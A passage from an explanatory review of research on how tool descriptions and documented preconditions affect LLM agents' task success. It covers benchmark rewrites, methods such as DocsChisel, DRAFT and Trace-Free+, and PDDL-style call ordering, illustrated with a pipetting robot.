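| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% → 21.2% | 0.33 → 0.39 | 9.46 → 6.97 | 61 → 33 |

The paper's main figures are medians over these four models. Task success rose by 5.85 percentage points, the share of checks passed rose by 15.12% in relative terms, and the number of steps rose by 67.46%. Results varied widely between models. Task success rose by 11 points for GPT-4.1 and by less than one for GLM-4.5, while Qwen3-Next used about a quarter fewer steps.

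Results also varied by subject. In finance, all four models improved, by 15 to 32.5 points. Across the 24 model-subject pairs, success rose in 13, stayed the same in six and fell in four (the 16.67% that the paper reports as regressions). In the remaining pair, GLM-4.5 on GitHub tasks, the agent could not run with the new text.

The regressions are weaker evidence of harm than the percentage suggests. Three of the four, all with Qwen3-Coder, are losses of one task each, out of 19 in 3D design, 39 in browser automation and 55 in web searching. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 lost five web-search tasks, but the team had replaced the benchmark's search tool to avoid a monthly query limit, so the new descriptions may not have caused the loss.

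The gains for GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 may also reflect any differences between the two set-ups, or ordinary variation between runs, as well as the effect of the text. The team copied the results with the original descriptions from Luo and colleagues instead of repeating those runs, because a full run of the benchmark costs between $75 and $600 per model.

Only Qwen3-Next ran with both versions under the same conditions. It solved 36 tasks with the original descriptions and 49 with the new ones, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.02), and six of the 13 extra tasks were in finance. The paper reports this p-value for the median of 5.85 points, but the test requires results for each task, which the team had only for this model. Qwen3-Next's context window was too small for the full new text, so it received only the purpose, guidelines and limitations. The best-controlled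 result is therefore a gain of 5.6 points from three components, and the evidence for adding all the components is weaker.

The evidence on steps is even less certain. The three models that used more steps are the ones with copied baselines. The one properly controlled model, Qwen3-Next, used fewer steps on average, yet a figure in the same paper shows that 74.2% of its tasks took more steps with the new text. Both can be true only if the remaining quarter of the tasks became shorter by more than 12 steps on average. This could happen if, for instance, the agent had been repeating the same actions on those tasks until it reached the step limit, but the paper does not explain it.

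Hasan and colleagues interpret the extra steps as deeper exploration. In one map task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of nine and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of eight, but the task still counted as a failure.

### Which components helped

The team next tested shorter versions of the new text to find out which components mattered. They chose five pairings, three in which the full rewrite had helped and two in which results had fallen. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the original descriptions in the first row.

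| Description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Maps, GPT-4.1 | GitHub, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| All components | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| All except examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
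| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

No version was best in every domain. In finance, purpose and guidelines alone beat the full text by four tasks out of 40. The guidelines for the share-price tool included an instruction to set the end date one day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price, which a model can't infer from the signature. GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the tool's limitations, which included the sentence "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". Hasan and colleagues suggest that this sentence cancelled some of the benefit of the guidelines, since it points out a problem without explaining what to do about it.

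Explaining the parameters helped least in several of the comparisons. In finance, adding only the tool's purpose and parameter explanations did not change the score. Some of these explanations probably repeated the schema. They could matter more for a tool like `aspirate(v, w, c)`, whose schema contains almost no information.

Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference in any of the five pairings. In total, the agents solved 57 of 192 tasks with examples and 52 without. The loss is small, but with only 19 to 55 tasks per pairing, the tests could easily miss a real difference. The result still suggests that examples should be the first thing to cut when space is short. Sample calls did help in Anthropic's internal test, but that test used tools with complicated parameters, and examples are less useful for simple tools.

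A laboratory should be careful about copying the version that scored highest in any one column. Each percentage seems to come from one run, and the team picked the best version after seeing the results, which tends to overstate its performance. Agents solved 46 tasks with both the best version and the full text, 15 with only the best version, and 11 with only the full text. Two runs with identical text would probably differ somewhat too.

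### What caused the improvement

GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new descriptions and was also on the jury that scored them. The jump to nearly perfect scores therefore shows mainly that the model can write descriptions that score well on a scale it has been given. The rise in task success does not have this weakness, because programs, not the jury, checked the outcomes.

It is harder to tell which change to the text helped, because Hasan and colleagues made several at once. The new descriptions were clearer and much longer, and they included facts the researchers had discovered by running the tools until they failed. A developer who only improves the wording might see a smaller gain. Facts about how a tool fails are easy to collect for a share-price service, but for a pipetting robot someone would have to provoke the errors, preferably in a simulator, which would only show errors involving the parts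 it models, such as the tip hitting a lid.

Wording can also change behaviour by itself. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested three models with different wordings of a tool's description and counted how often they called the tool. On graph problems, Phi-4 called it in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes, depending on the wording. Qwen3-8B's rate ranged from 81% to 96%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 79% to 87%. Moving the description into the system message without changing its text also shifted call rates considerably. These are small models, and larger ones may vary less.

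An agent that calls its tools more often has more chances to succeed, so part of GPT-4.1's gain on the benchmark could have come from longer descriptions that simply prompted it to keep going. Qwen3-Next doesn't fit this explanation well, since it solved more tasks with fewer steps on average. A direct test would compare the new descriptions with equally long ones that add no information, or change one field at a time.

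Wang and colleagues controlled for description length, but they measured only which tool a model chose. They took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's descriptions in each group, keeping the length similar. They also replaced the tool names with random codes so that only the descriptions could influence the choice. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The content of the descriptions clearly affected the choice, at least for this model. But because all five servers did the same job, choosing the rewritten one did not improve the result.

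In another experiment, Wang and colleagues improved or worsened one quality of a description at a time. Stating clearly what the tool does and when to use it raised the tool's chance of being selected by 11.6 percentage points. Accuracy raised it by 8.8 points, and complete information about parameters, return values and side effects raised it by 5.9. When users wrote detailed requests, the effect of completeness grew to 8.3 points. Laboratory requests often specify volumes, wells and incubation times, so completeness may matter more in laboratories than the 5.9-point average suggests.

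The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from scientific tasks. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, including atomic force microscopy and a simulated chemical analysis with a limited amount of sample. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with tool documentation at three levels of detail. In their statistical model of what determines success, the level of detail accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, compared with 41.4% for the language models' reasoning ability and 30.1% for the domain and breadth of the task.

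The two findings can both be right. If the shortest documentation in the scientific tasks already contained what the agent needed, longer versions had little to add. In the MCP study, many descriptions were a single vague sentence, and some of the rewritten ones supplied a fact the task depended on. Adding the unit and the lid warning to "Aspirate liquid" makes more difference than then expanding the description to a full page. The scientific tasks also demanded a lot of reasoning, and Ríos-García and colleagues found that in 68% of runs agents ignored evidence they had gathered, a problem that longer documentation probably would not fix.

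### What extra steps cost on an instrument

In MCP-Universe, an unnecessary step usually wastes a little time and money. On a robot, the effect depends on which call the agent adds. With 67% more calls, the seven-call transfer from A1 to B1 would take about 12. If the five extra calls only check what is on the deck, the transfer takes perhaps a few seconds longer, and the agent may notice a missing plate. If one of them is a second `aspirate`, however, it spoils the transfer.

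Slow instruments make the difference larger. Suppose an agent needs ten half-hour growth runs on a thin-film reactor to find good exposure times. With 67% more runs, the search would take more than eight hours instead of five and use proportionally more precursor. The benchmark can't show whether this would happen, because it counts all steps equally and none of its tasks involves an instrument.

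Failures are also expensive in a laboratory, which can justify the extra steps. If every failed attempt ruined a plate, GPT-4.1 would ruin about 4.5 plates per success with the original descriptions and about 2.4 with the rewritten ones, for roughly the same number of steps per success. GLM-4.5 would ruin about three plates per success with either set of descriptions, but would take twice as many steps with the rewritten ones. This assumes that laboratory tasks behave like the benchmark's, which nobody has shown, but a laboratory could do the same calculation with its own success rates and costs.

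Hasan and colleagues recommend limiting the number of steps an agent can take when it uses fuller descriptions. A simple limit is risky on a robot because it can stop the agent halfway through a transfer, with liquid in the tip and the lid off the plate. A safer design would limit only the calls that move or consume something, leave the agent free to check the deck, and have ordinary software finish or safely abandon a transfer when the limit is reached.

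## Changing one field at a time and rewriting descriptions automatically

Hasan and colleagues changed several parts of each description at once. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOCSCHISEL*, added or removed one kind of information at a time and measured how often an agent then completed its tasks. They also built DocsChisel, a program that edits descriptions in the same way, based on the agent's failed runs.

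### Seventeen kinds of information

To see what existing documentation contains, the team first collected 24,955 tools from 14 datasets for training or testing agents. The datasets cover areas such as office work, web services, phone shortcuts and software repair, but none is devoted to laboratory equipment. Three of the researchers separately listed the kinds of information they found, then agreed on 17, which they call fields. The table shows how many datasets include each field, with an example for `aspirate`.

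| Field | Datasets (of 14) | For `aspirate` |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 14 | `aspirate` |
| What the tool does | 14 | Draws liquid into the tip |
| Parameter names | 13 | `volume`, `well` |
| Parameter types | 13 | Number, text |
| Parameter descriptions | 12 | Volume in µL |
| Which parameters are required | 10 | Both |
| Which parameters are optional | 7 | None |
| Task domain | 6 | Liquid handling |
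| Type of the returned value | 5 | Number |
| Description of the returned value | 5 | Total volume in the tip |
| Code | 5 | The function's source |
| Name of the returned value | 4 | `tip_volume` |
| Usage examples | 4 | `aspirate(50, "A1")` |
| Response template | 4 | `{"tip_volume": 50}` |
| Default values | 3 | None |
| Usage guidance | 2 | Use the washer to empty a plate |
| Invocation constraints | 2 | Attach a tip first |

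An invocation constraint is any condition or restriction on calling the tool, such as a precondition or a limit on how often an agent may call a service. Only two datasets, or one in seven, have this field. The proportion of tools that have it may differ, because the datasets range from 13 tools to 16,464 and the tools within a dataset usually share a format.

### Adding and removing single fields

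Lu and colleagues ran the experiment in WorkBench, a simulated office with 26 tools for data analysis, email, calendars, projects and customer records. They removed the field being tested if the documentation already had it, and otherwise wrote it by hand from the original text, the tool's code and the correct outcomes of the tasks. They left all other fields unchanged. The main agent was GPT-4o in a ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools.

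The paper presents results for three of the five office domains: data analysis, email and calendars. Adding invocation constraints raised GPT-4o's task success rate in all three, by 0.75 to 11.25 percentage points. Removing any of five other fields always lowered success: the tool's name, the task domain, the optional flags, the type of the returned value and the response template. Removing the task domain lowered it by 3.75 to 13.75 points. The remaining 11 fields had mixed effects. Marking the required parameters, for instance, raised success by 2.5 points in data analysis and 0.75 in calendars but lowered it by 5.61 in email.

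The effects also differed between models. The researchers repeated the data-analysis tests with GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and for 12 of the 17 fields, the direction of the effect was not the same across these two models and GPT-4o. Removing the optional flags lowered success for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Haiku. The written results give the effect of invocation constraints only for GPT-4o and do not show whether this field was among the 12. Replacing the single GPT-4o agent with a team of agents also reversed several effects, including that of the sentence describing what the tool does.

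Lu and colleagues conclude that no fixed format suits every agent, but their counts are weaker evidence for this than they look, because chance alone would produce similar ones. If no field had any real effect and success were equally likely to rise or fall, three models would agree on a field one time in four, so about 13 of the 17 fields would show a mixed result. The team found 12. Likewise, about four fields would look consistent across three domains, and the team found six. The size of the changes, 6.34 points on average, is better evidence that some effects are real. But Lu and colleagues describe repeated runs and significance tests only for their optimiser, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

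The result for invocation constraints therefore deserves some caution. A useless field would improve all three domains by chance one time in eight, and the smallest gain was only 0.75 points. The largest gain was nearly twice the average change and is harder to dismiss. It also has a plausible explanation, since the people who wrote the constraints had seen the code and the correct outcomes, so the new text probably gave the model facts it had no other way to learn. "Attach a tip first" is a similar fact, and anyone who has used the robot could add it in a minute. WorkBench doesn't show how much that would help in a laboratory, because its tools change only simulated office records.

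### How DocsChisel edits a description

DocsChisel needs the agent that will use the tools, the tools with their existing documentation, and a set of requests with known correct solutions. It groups the requests by domain and works on one tool at a time:

1. **Run.** The agent attempts the requests that need this tool. DocsChisel saves the model's reasoning, its calls, the results and any error messages.
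2. **Diagnose.** A language model compares each failed run with the correct solution and the current documentation. It describes the mistake and names the fields that may have caused it.
3. **Plan.** The model turns each diagnosis into edits, which can add, remove or refine a field. It then merges duplicate edits and resolves conflicting ones.
4. **Rewrite.** The model applies the plan to the original documentation. It does not start from the latest version, because errors could build up over repeated rewriting.
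5. **Test.** The agent runs again with the new text for this tool and the old text for all the others. The new version becomes a candidate if it does at least as well as the original on a separate set of validation requests.
6. **Check for regressions.** DocsChisel also repeats the requests from step 1 and looks for any that succeeded with the original text and now fail. It records these, along with the edits that worked, in a memory that later rounds and other tools in the domain can use.

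After five rounds, DocsChisel keeps the candidate with the best validation result. If several are tied, it keeps the shortest.

If an agent calls `aspirate` without a tip and gets a `NoTipError`, the diagnosis would probably be a missing invocation constraint, and the next version of the description might include "Call pick_up_tip first". The known solutions matter more when no error appears. If the agent leaves the lid on and the robot has no lid sensor, the run record may look normal, but the known solution includes a `remove_lid` call that the agent never made.

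Despite the regression check, a version that breaks a request can still be selected if it does well in validation, and the validation sets are small. Lu and colleagues tested DocsChisel on 74 tools and 2,072 requests from the WorkBench and API-Bank benchmarks. They used half the requests for diagnosis and 40% for the final test, which left 207 for validation. That is about three per tool, or somewhat more since a request that needs several tools counts for each. An edit that causes a rare failure could easily pass validation.

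The memory seems to help. With GPT-4o on data-analysis tasks, the success rate rose from about 31% after one round to 56.25% after five. The 31% is calculated from the reported relative gain of 80%. Without the memory, the rate mostly stopped improving after the second round, at about 32%. The process took an average of 12.65 minutes per tool, and the descriptions grew from about 153 tokens to 189.

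### What a gain of 95.89% means

Across all settings, DocsChisel's descriptions raised the task success rate by an average of 95.89% over the originals. This is a relative gain, meaning the increase divided by the starting rate. Rises from 10% to 20% and from 40% to 80% are both relative gains of 100%, although the first adds 10 successes per 100 tasks and the second adds 40.

Averaging relative gains can exaggerate the improvement further, because the settings with the lowest starting rates dominate the average. Here is an invented example with two domains of equal size:

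| | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 5% | 20% | 15 | 300% |
| Calendar | 60% | 66% | 6 | 10% |
| Mean of the column | 32.5% | 43% | 10.5 | 155% |

The mean relative gain is 155%, but the agent's overall success rate rose from 32.5% to 43%, a relative gain of 32%.

Low starting success rates probably also help explain DocsChisel's average gain of 194.22% across the nine task domains. A success rate above 34% cannot rise by that much without passing 100%, so at least some domains must have started low. Lu and colleagues note that the gains were especially clear in email, customer records, health and smart-home tasks, where agents often had low success rates with the older documentation.

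The absolute rates are more useful for deciding whether to trust an agent. The team reports them for GPT-4o on data-analysis tasks, with three different models rewriting the descriptions.

| Model that rewrote the documentation | Right set of tools | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.50% | 21.25% |
| GLM-5 | 73.75% | 35.63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.75% | 56.25% |

With the best documentation, the agent still failed 44% of the tasks, even though it chose the right tools in nearly all of them. The measure of tool choice only compares the set of tools the agent called with the correct set, so it does not reflect arguments, repeated calls or order. An agent that aspirated before picking up the tip would still get a perfect score.

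### Three other ways to rewrite descriptions

EasyTool (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2025) rewrites tool documentation without starting from failed tasks, mainly by compressing it. ChatGPT first reduces a tool's documentation to a short statement of its purpose and functions. It then writes a scenario for each function with sample parameters, which the researchers checked by running the tools. On ToolBench, a benchmark built from real web services, the average length of the documentation fell from 2,530 tokens to 748. GPT-4's success rate rose from 46.0% to 70.0%, as judged by GPT-4, and GPT-4o's from 63.8% to 77.0%.

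Much of the original ToolBench text was removable clutter, such as web addresses and identifiers. The documentation in Lu and colleagues' tests averaged only 153 tokens, which EasyTool cut to 83, and compressing text that short is more likely to remove something useful. EasyTool first prompts a model for the tool's purpose "without irrelevant information", a step that could well drop a lid warning. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that EasyTool handles each tool's documentation separately and neglects dependencies between tools.

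*From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes DRAFT, a method that finds facts missing from a tool's documentation by calling the tool. In each round, a first prompt has a model write a realistic request and its parameters, and the program makes the call. A second prompt has a model compare the result with the documentation and suggest changes, and a third has a model rewrite the text and propose what to try next. New requests must differ enough from earlier ones. The process ends after five rounds, or sooner if two successive versions are nearly the same. For a movie service's person-lookup tool, the first trial used an invalid ID, and the rewriting model recorded the problem. By the third round, a trial with a valid ID had worked, and the model could describe what the tool returned.

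Qu and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which the agent's calls included the correct sequence, in order but possibly with other calls in between. For GPT-4o, DRAFT raised this share from 71% to 88% on movie tasks, from 28% to 70% on music tasks and from 37% to 51% on ToolBench. A second baseline, which kept the original documentation but let the agent search through alternative sequences of calls, reached 74%, 65% and 41%. DRAFT beat this baseline by 14, 5 and 10 points, but the 5 points on music amount to only three of the 57 tasks. Because the measure allows extra calls, a transfer with a second, unwanted `aspirate` would count as correct.

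More rounds were not always better. When the researchers switched off early stopping, GPT-4o's score on movie tasks fell from 88% to 80%, which they attribute to redundant text. DRAFT's trial calls also reveal little about the order in which tools must be called, because the prompt steers it towards requests that need a single call. A lone call to `aspirate` on an idle robot would produce a useful `NoTipError`, but DRAFT would have trouble getting past this error to find out what happens with a tip attached and the lid still on.

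In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid trial calls on new tools. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write better descriptions, using 991 web tools for which they had records of successful and failed runs. Most early training examples included a summary of these records, but most later ones did not, so the model had to learn to anticipate common problems. The finished system, Trace-Free+, needs only a tool's name, schema and existing description.

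One test case for Trace-Free+ was a service that rates how walkable an address is. The original description was little more than "Get Walk Score", and someone had copied its explanation of the output format from a movie service. Without ever having called the service, Trace-Free+ added that latitude must lie between −90 and 90 and that the format must be "json" or empty.

On requests that needed several tools, Trace-Free+ raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 33.5% to 44.6%. But an ordinary prompt with general advice on writing descriptions reached 41.5%, so the training added only about 3 of the 11 points. On requests that needed one tool, the ordinary prompt did slightly better, with 61.6% against 60.7%. The training helped more on the movie tasks, where success was 49.5% with the original text, 58.0% with the ordinary prompt and 74.9% with Trace-Free+. In all these tests, the software made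 the correct call after every step, whatever the agent had chosen, so a mistake could not affect the next step as it can on a robot.

Of the descriptions Trace-Free+ writes, 30.0% mention another tool that supplies a needed value, compared with 0.3% of the originals. For example, a player's ID must come from a search for players. The link between `pick_up_tip` and `aspirate` is different because no argument of `aspirate` comes from `pick_up_tip`, and nothing in the schema shows that the two are connected. Guo and colleagues warn that the model may invent constraints, such as ranges that a server doesn't enforce, but they did not measure how often this happens. An invented minimum volume would only make an agent refuse some valid transfers, but an invented maximum above the real one could lead it to overfill the tip.

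The table compares the four methods. The results come from different benchmarks and measures, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it does | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyTool | Documentation | Shortens it and adds sample calls | GPT-4, web services: 46.0% → 70.0% |
| DRAFT | Documentation and a working tool | Makes up to five trial calls, rewriting after each | GPT-4o, web services: 41% → 51% |
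| Trace-Free+ | Schema and description | Rewrites once, with a model trained on other tools | GPT-4.1, multi-tool requests: 33.5% → 44.6% |
| DocsChisel | Documentation, working tools, the agent and solved requests | Edits fields for up to five rounds after failed tasks | GPT-4o, data analysis: about 34% → 56% |

The 34% in the last row is the success rate of the better of EasyTool and DRAFT on the same tasks, calculated from the 63.61% relative advantage that Lu and colleagues report for DocsChisel. DocsChisel had the highest average success in every setting they tested, but it also had much more information than the other two methods, because it saw the correct solutions to hundreds of requests similar to those in the final test. Its lead also depended on which model did the rewriting. When GPT-4o did it, the agent's success rate was 21.25%, well below 34%.

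### How much rewriting is enough

Several results, including that of Guo and colleagues' ordinary prompt, suggest that the first rewrite brings most of the benefit. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports that one rewrite based on the agent's wrong choices captured most of the available improvement in a production system where the agent chooses between skills, which are packaged sets of instructions. DocsChisel's later rounds added far more, but its agent had to complete whole tasks, and each round could uncover a mistake that an earlier mistake had hidden. The pipetting robot is closer to this second case, because an agent that doesn't attach a tip won't get far enough to hit the lid.

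Gains outside benchmarks may be smaller. *AT-AT* (2026) reports a trial at Netflix, which rewrote the tool descriptions on three of its MCP servers after studying records of agents' runs. On new tasks, the pass rate rose for only one server, although each of the three had fewer tool errors, lower cost or both. Netflix had chosen heavily used servers with failures that a rewrite might fix, so an average server might benefit less.

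It is also unclear whether a laboratory would have to repeat the work for every model. The mixed results of Lu and colleagues suggest that it would, but DRAFT's descriptions, based on trials with GPT-4o, also helped GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. Descriptions from Trace-Free+ helped GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on a function-calling benchmark, though only by a point or two. The results may differ because facts about a tool help any model that lacks them, while the value of a flag or a template depends on the model. The need for a tip is a fact about the robot, so a sentence stating it should still be useful after the laboratory changes models.

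### Trial and error when each run uses a sample

DocsChisel learns from failures and needs many runs. Failed calls do almost no harm when the tool is a movie service, but in a laboratory they can ruin samples. In Lu and colleagues' tests, DocsChisel had about 17 requests per tool, 14 for diagnosis and three for validation. Suppose a laboratory wrote 17 transfer requests for the robot with seven calls. Every transfer uses all seven tools, so the agent would attempt the 17 requests once with the original text, and then again in each of five rounds for each tool, for a total of 17 + 7 × 5 × 17 = 612 runs. At five minutes each, the runs would take 51 hours. If 40% failed, the laboratory could lose about 245 samples.

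The robot would also have to start each run in the same state. If one run ends with a used tip on the pipette, the next agent can aspirate without picking one up, and the missing instruction goes unnoticed. A person or a reliable program would have to clear the deck, replace the plate and put its lid back on after every run. New equipment could mean repeating some of this work. Wu, Meij and Yilmaz, in *Beyond Static Toolsets*, point out that tools change over time and that an agent has to adapt without losing abilities it already had.

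DRAFT would need at most 35 trial calls for the seven tools, but it deliberately tries unusual inputs, which is risky on a real instrument. Trace-Free+ needs no runs, and Guo and colleagues designed it partly for cases where safety or privacy rules out collecting records of runs. A laboratory could use such a method for a first draft and ask someone who knows the robot to check every constraint.

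A simulator could replace most of the runs if it tracks the tip, the plate and the lid and returns the same errors as the robot. All 612 attempts would take only computing time, and the deck would be easy to reset. The simulator could expose wrong call orders, out-of-range volumes and badly written well names. But Opentrons' simulator, for example, would let an agent aspirate from an empty well without an error, so the runs would give an optimiser no evidence that a warning is needed.

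Runs on the real robot with water could fill part of this gap, since they would show collisions, missing tips and empty wells without using up samples. But water doesn't behave like glycerol, so the laboratory would still need some runs with the real liquids, preferably after settling on the final text.

An optimiser might delete a warning that the simulator never tests. If the simulated plate has no lid, the agent would succeed equally often with or without the lid warning, and DocsChisel would choose the shorter description. The agent would then use that description on a robot that handles plates with lids. The simplest protection is to keep known preconditions in a part of the description that the optimiser cannot edit.

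## Stating preconditions and call order

Preconditions are easier to keep separate from the rest of a description if they have a fixed format. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced such a format in 1971 with STRIPS, a program for automated planning, which is the study of how to compute sequences of actions. In 1998, Drew McDermott and colleagues turned it into a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

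### Preconditions and effects

In STRIPS, the state of the world is a set of facts, and any fact that isn't in the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions, facts that it adds to the state and facts that it removes. The added and removed facts together are the action's *effects*. For the pipetting robot, the calls might look like this:

| Call | Preconditions | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
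| `home` | None | Arm homed | Nothing |
| `load_plate` | None | Plate on deck | Plate open |
| `remove_lid` | Plate on deck | Plate open | Nothing |
| `pick_up_tip` | Arm homed, plate on deck | Tip attached | Nothing |
| `aspirate` | Tip attached, plate open | Liquid in tip | Nothing |
| `dispense` | Liquid in tip, plate open | Liquid in B1 | Liquid in tip |
| `drop_tip` | Tip attached | Tip in waste | Tip attached, liquid in tip |

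If *s* is the current state, the agent may make a call *a* only when every precondition of *a* is in *s*, written pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The call then produces a new state:

*s*′ = (*s* − removes(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*)

A plan is a sequence of permitted calls that ends in a state containing the goal, here liquid in B1 and the used tip in the waste. PDDL expresses the last row of the table as follows:

```
(:action drop_tip
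  :precondition (tip_attached)
  :effect (and (tip_in_waste)
               (not (tip_attached))
               (not (liquid_in_tip))))
```

The table implies several *ordering constraints*, rules that one call must come before or after another. `aspirate` requires "plate open", which only `remove_lid` adds, so `remove_lid` is a *prerequisite call* for `aspirate`. Constraints also arise when a call removes a fact. `drop_tip` removes the tip, so it must come after `dispense`. `load_plate` brings a new lid, so an agent that changes plates must call `remove_lid` again. A docstring that only lists what to call first would omit these last two rules.

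No such table can be complete. The robot also needs power, an unblocked tip and enough liquid in A1. The computer scientist John McCarthy illustrated the problem with crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and somebody can always think of another requirement. Documentation therefore has to be selective, and the most useful preconditions to include are probably those that the agent's own calls can create or undo, and those that the robot does not check.

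### Physical state, data, resources and time

The rules about tips and lids concern physical state, which the schema of `aspirate` does not show. Constraints on data are easier to spot because the schema lists a required plate number, so a model can detect when the number is missing.

*Shared resources* violate classical planning's assumption that only the planner's own actions change the state. If two agents share a plate washer, one can check that it is free, plan to use it and then find it occupied. The laboratory could add a call that reserves the washer and returns a reservation number, which the washing call then requires. This turns the resource constraint into a data constraint, which appears in the schema as a required input.

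Some steps need a minimum wait, and others have a deadline. A later version of the planning language, PDDL2.1, gives actions a duration. As *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) explains, a condition can apply at the start of an action, at its end, or "over all", which means throughout the action except at its two end points. If an incubator must stay at 37 °C from the first moment to the last, the action needs all three conditions. *PDDL2.1* (2011) keeps the language simple by not allowing references to moments in the middle of an action, so a planner has to link several shorter actions to add a reagent ten minutes into an incubation.

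A docstring can state a time limit in one sentence, such as "Read the plate within 10 minutes of adding the dye." But the agent can obey it only if the harness supplies the time, because a list of calls doesn't show how long each one took.

### How many orders work

The seven calls can go in 7! = 5,040 different orders if the agent uses each one once. Only five of these orders work. All five end with `aspirate`, `dispense` and `drop_tip`, and they begin as follows:

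1. `home`, `load_plate`, `remove_lid`, `pick_up_tip`
2. `home`, `load_plate`, `pick_up_tip`, `remove_lid`
3. `load_plate`, `home`, `remove_lid`, `pick_up_tip`
4. `load_plate`, `home`, `pick_up_tip`, `remove_lid`
5. `load_plate`, `remove_lid`, `home`, `pick_up_tip`

Both `home` and `load_plate` must come before `pick_up_tip`, in either order. `remove_lid` can go anywhere between `load_plate` and `aspirate`, which leaves two positions when `load_plate` comes second and three when it comes first, for a total of five valid orders. The machine itself could pick up a tip before the plate arrives, but the laboratory forbids this so that a clean tip doesn't hang uncovered while the robot fetches the plate. Without this rule, six orders would work.

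Suppose the documentation doesn't say that `remove_lid` needs a plate on the deck, or that `aspirate` and `dispense` need an open plate. The other six calls have two possible orders, and `remove_lid` could go in any of seven positions in each, so the documentation permits 14 orders. Five of them work. In three, the robot tries to take the lid off before there is a plate, which would probably cause an error. In the remaining six, the tip hits the lid.

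| Rules missing from the documentation | Orders permitted | Orders that work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| `load_plate` before `remove_lid` | 8 | 5 |
| `remove_lid` before `aspirate` and `dispense` | 11 | 5 |
| Both | 14 | 5 |

If there is room for only one lid rule, it should state that `aspirate` and `dispense` need an open plate. Omitting this rule permits more incorrect call orders than omitting the other lid rules, and all of those orders end in a collision.

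A simple list can also leave the call order unstated. The line "Call these first: home, load_plate, remove_lid, pick_up_tip" in the docstring of `aspirate` does not state that the calls must go in that order, so taken literally it permits all 24 possible orders. A model would probably follow the order in which the calls appear, which happens to work. Sorting the list alphabetically would also happen to work, because `pick_up_tip` would still come after `home` and `load_plate`.

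These counts measure how much the documentation leaves unspecified, and they don't predict how often an agent will fail. An agent that picked one of the 14 orders at random would succeed 36% of the time, but models don't choose at random. A model may well guess that the lid must come off first, because the name `remove_lid` suggests that the plate has a lid and the model has probably seen many protocols in which people take lids off before pipetting. Guessing is riskier where a laboratory departs from common practice. For example, if the plates had a seal that the tip is meant to pierce, a model might remove the seal and let the samples evaporate.

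### Where to write a rule

An early experiment suggests that descriptions matter more when actions have many preconditions. In *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote Python functions that combined a simulated robot's basic actions, along with a description of each function's expected result, preconditions, inputs and outputs. Removing these descriptions lowered GPT-4's success rate from 82.8% to 78.5% in four planning tasks, including mixing cocktails and stacking blocks. In AlfWorld, a simulated household, the success rate barely changed (72.2% with descriptions and 72.4% without).

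Zhao and colleagues suggest that the many preconditions in the planning tasks explain the difference, but they did not test this. Removing the usage examples lowered success more, by 5.4 points in the planning tasks and 6.8 in the household tasks, even though the examples were often wrong. The team thinks the examples still encouraged the agent to use the new functions.

Lu and colleagues' office tests, in which adding invocation constraints helped GPT-4o, also favour writing preconditions down. Neither study compared different places for the same rule. For the robot, there are at least four:

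| Place | Possible text |
|---|---|
| Docstring of the dependent call, `aspirate` | "The plate must be open. If the lid is on, call remove_lid." |
| Docstring of the prerequisite call, `remove_lid` | "Opens the plate, which aspirate and dispense require." |
| Workflow guide for all the tools | "For each new plate, call load_plate and remove_lid before pipetting." |
| Error message | "No tip attached. Call pick_up_tip, then try again." |

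The docstring of `aspirate` is probably the safest single place to state that `remove_lid` must be called first. Some harnesses load a tool definition only when the model searches for it, and a search for a way to draw liquid could find `aspirate` but not `remove_lid`. A rule written only under `remove_lid` would then never reach the model. For tools loaded this way, OpenAI advises developers to put detailed guidance in each function's description and keep the group description short.

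A tool description is more useful if it names the required condition as well as the calls to make first. "Call load_plate and remove_lid first" is correct for the first transfer, but an agent that followed it again before the second would fetch another plate. "The plate must be open" is correct for both transfers. However, this sentence has to be repeated in the description of every tool that reaches into a well, and if the laboratory switches to plates without lids, somebody has to find and edit each copy.

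The docstring of `remove_lid` is still the best place to describe that call's effects, including how long they last. An agent that has read "The plate stays open until you load another" has less reason to call `remove_lid` twice.

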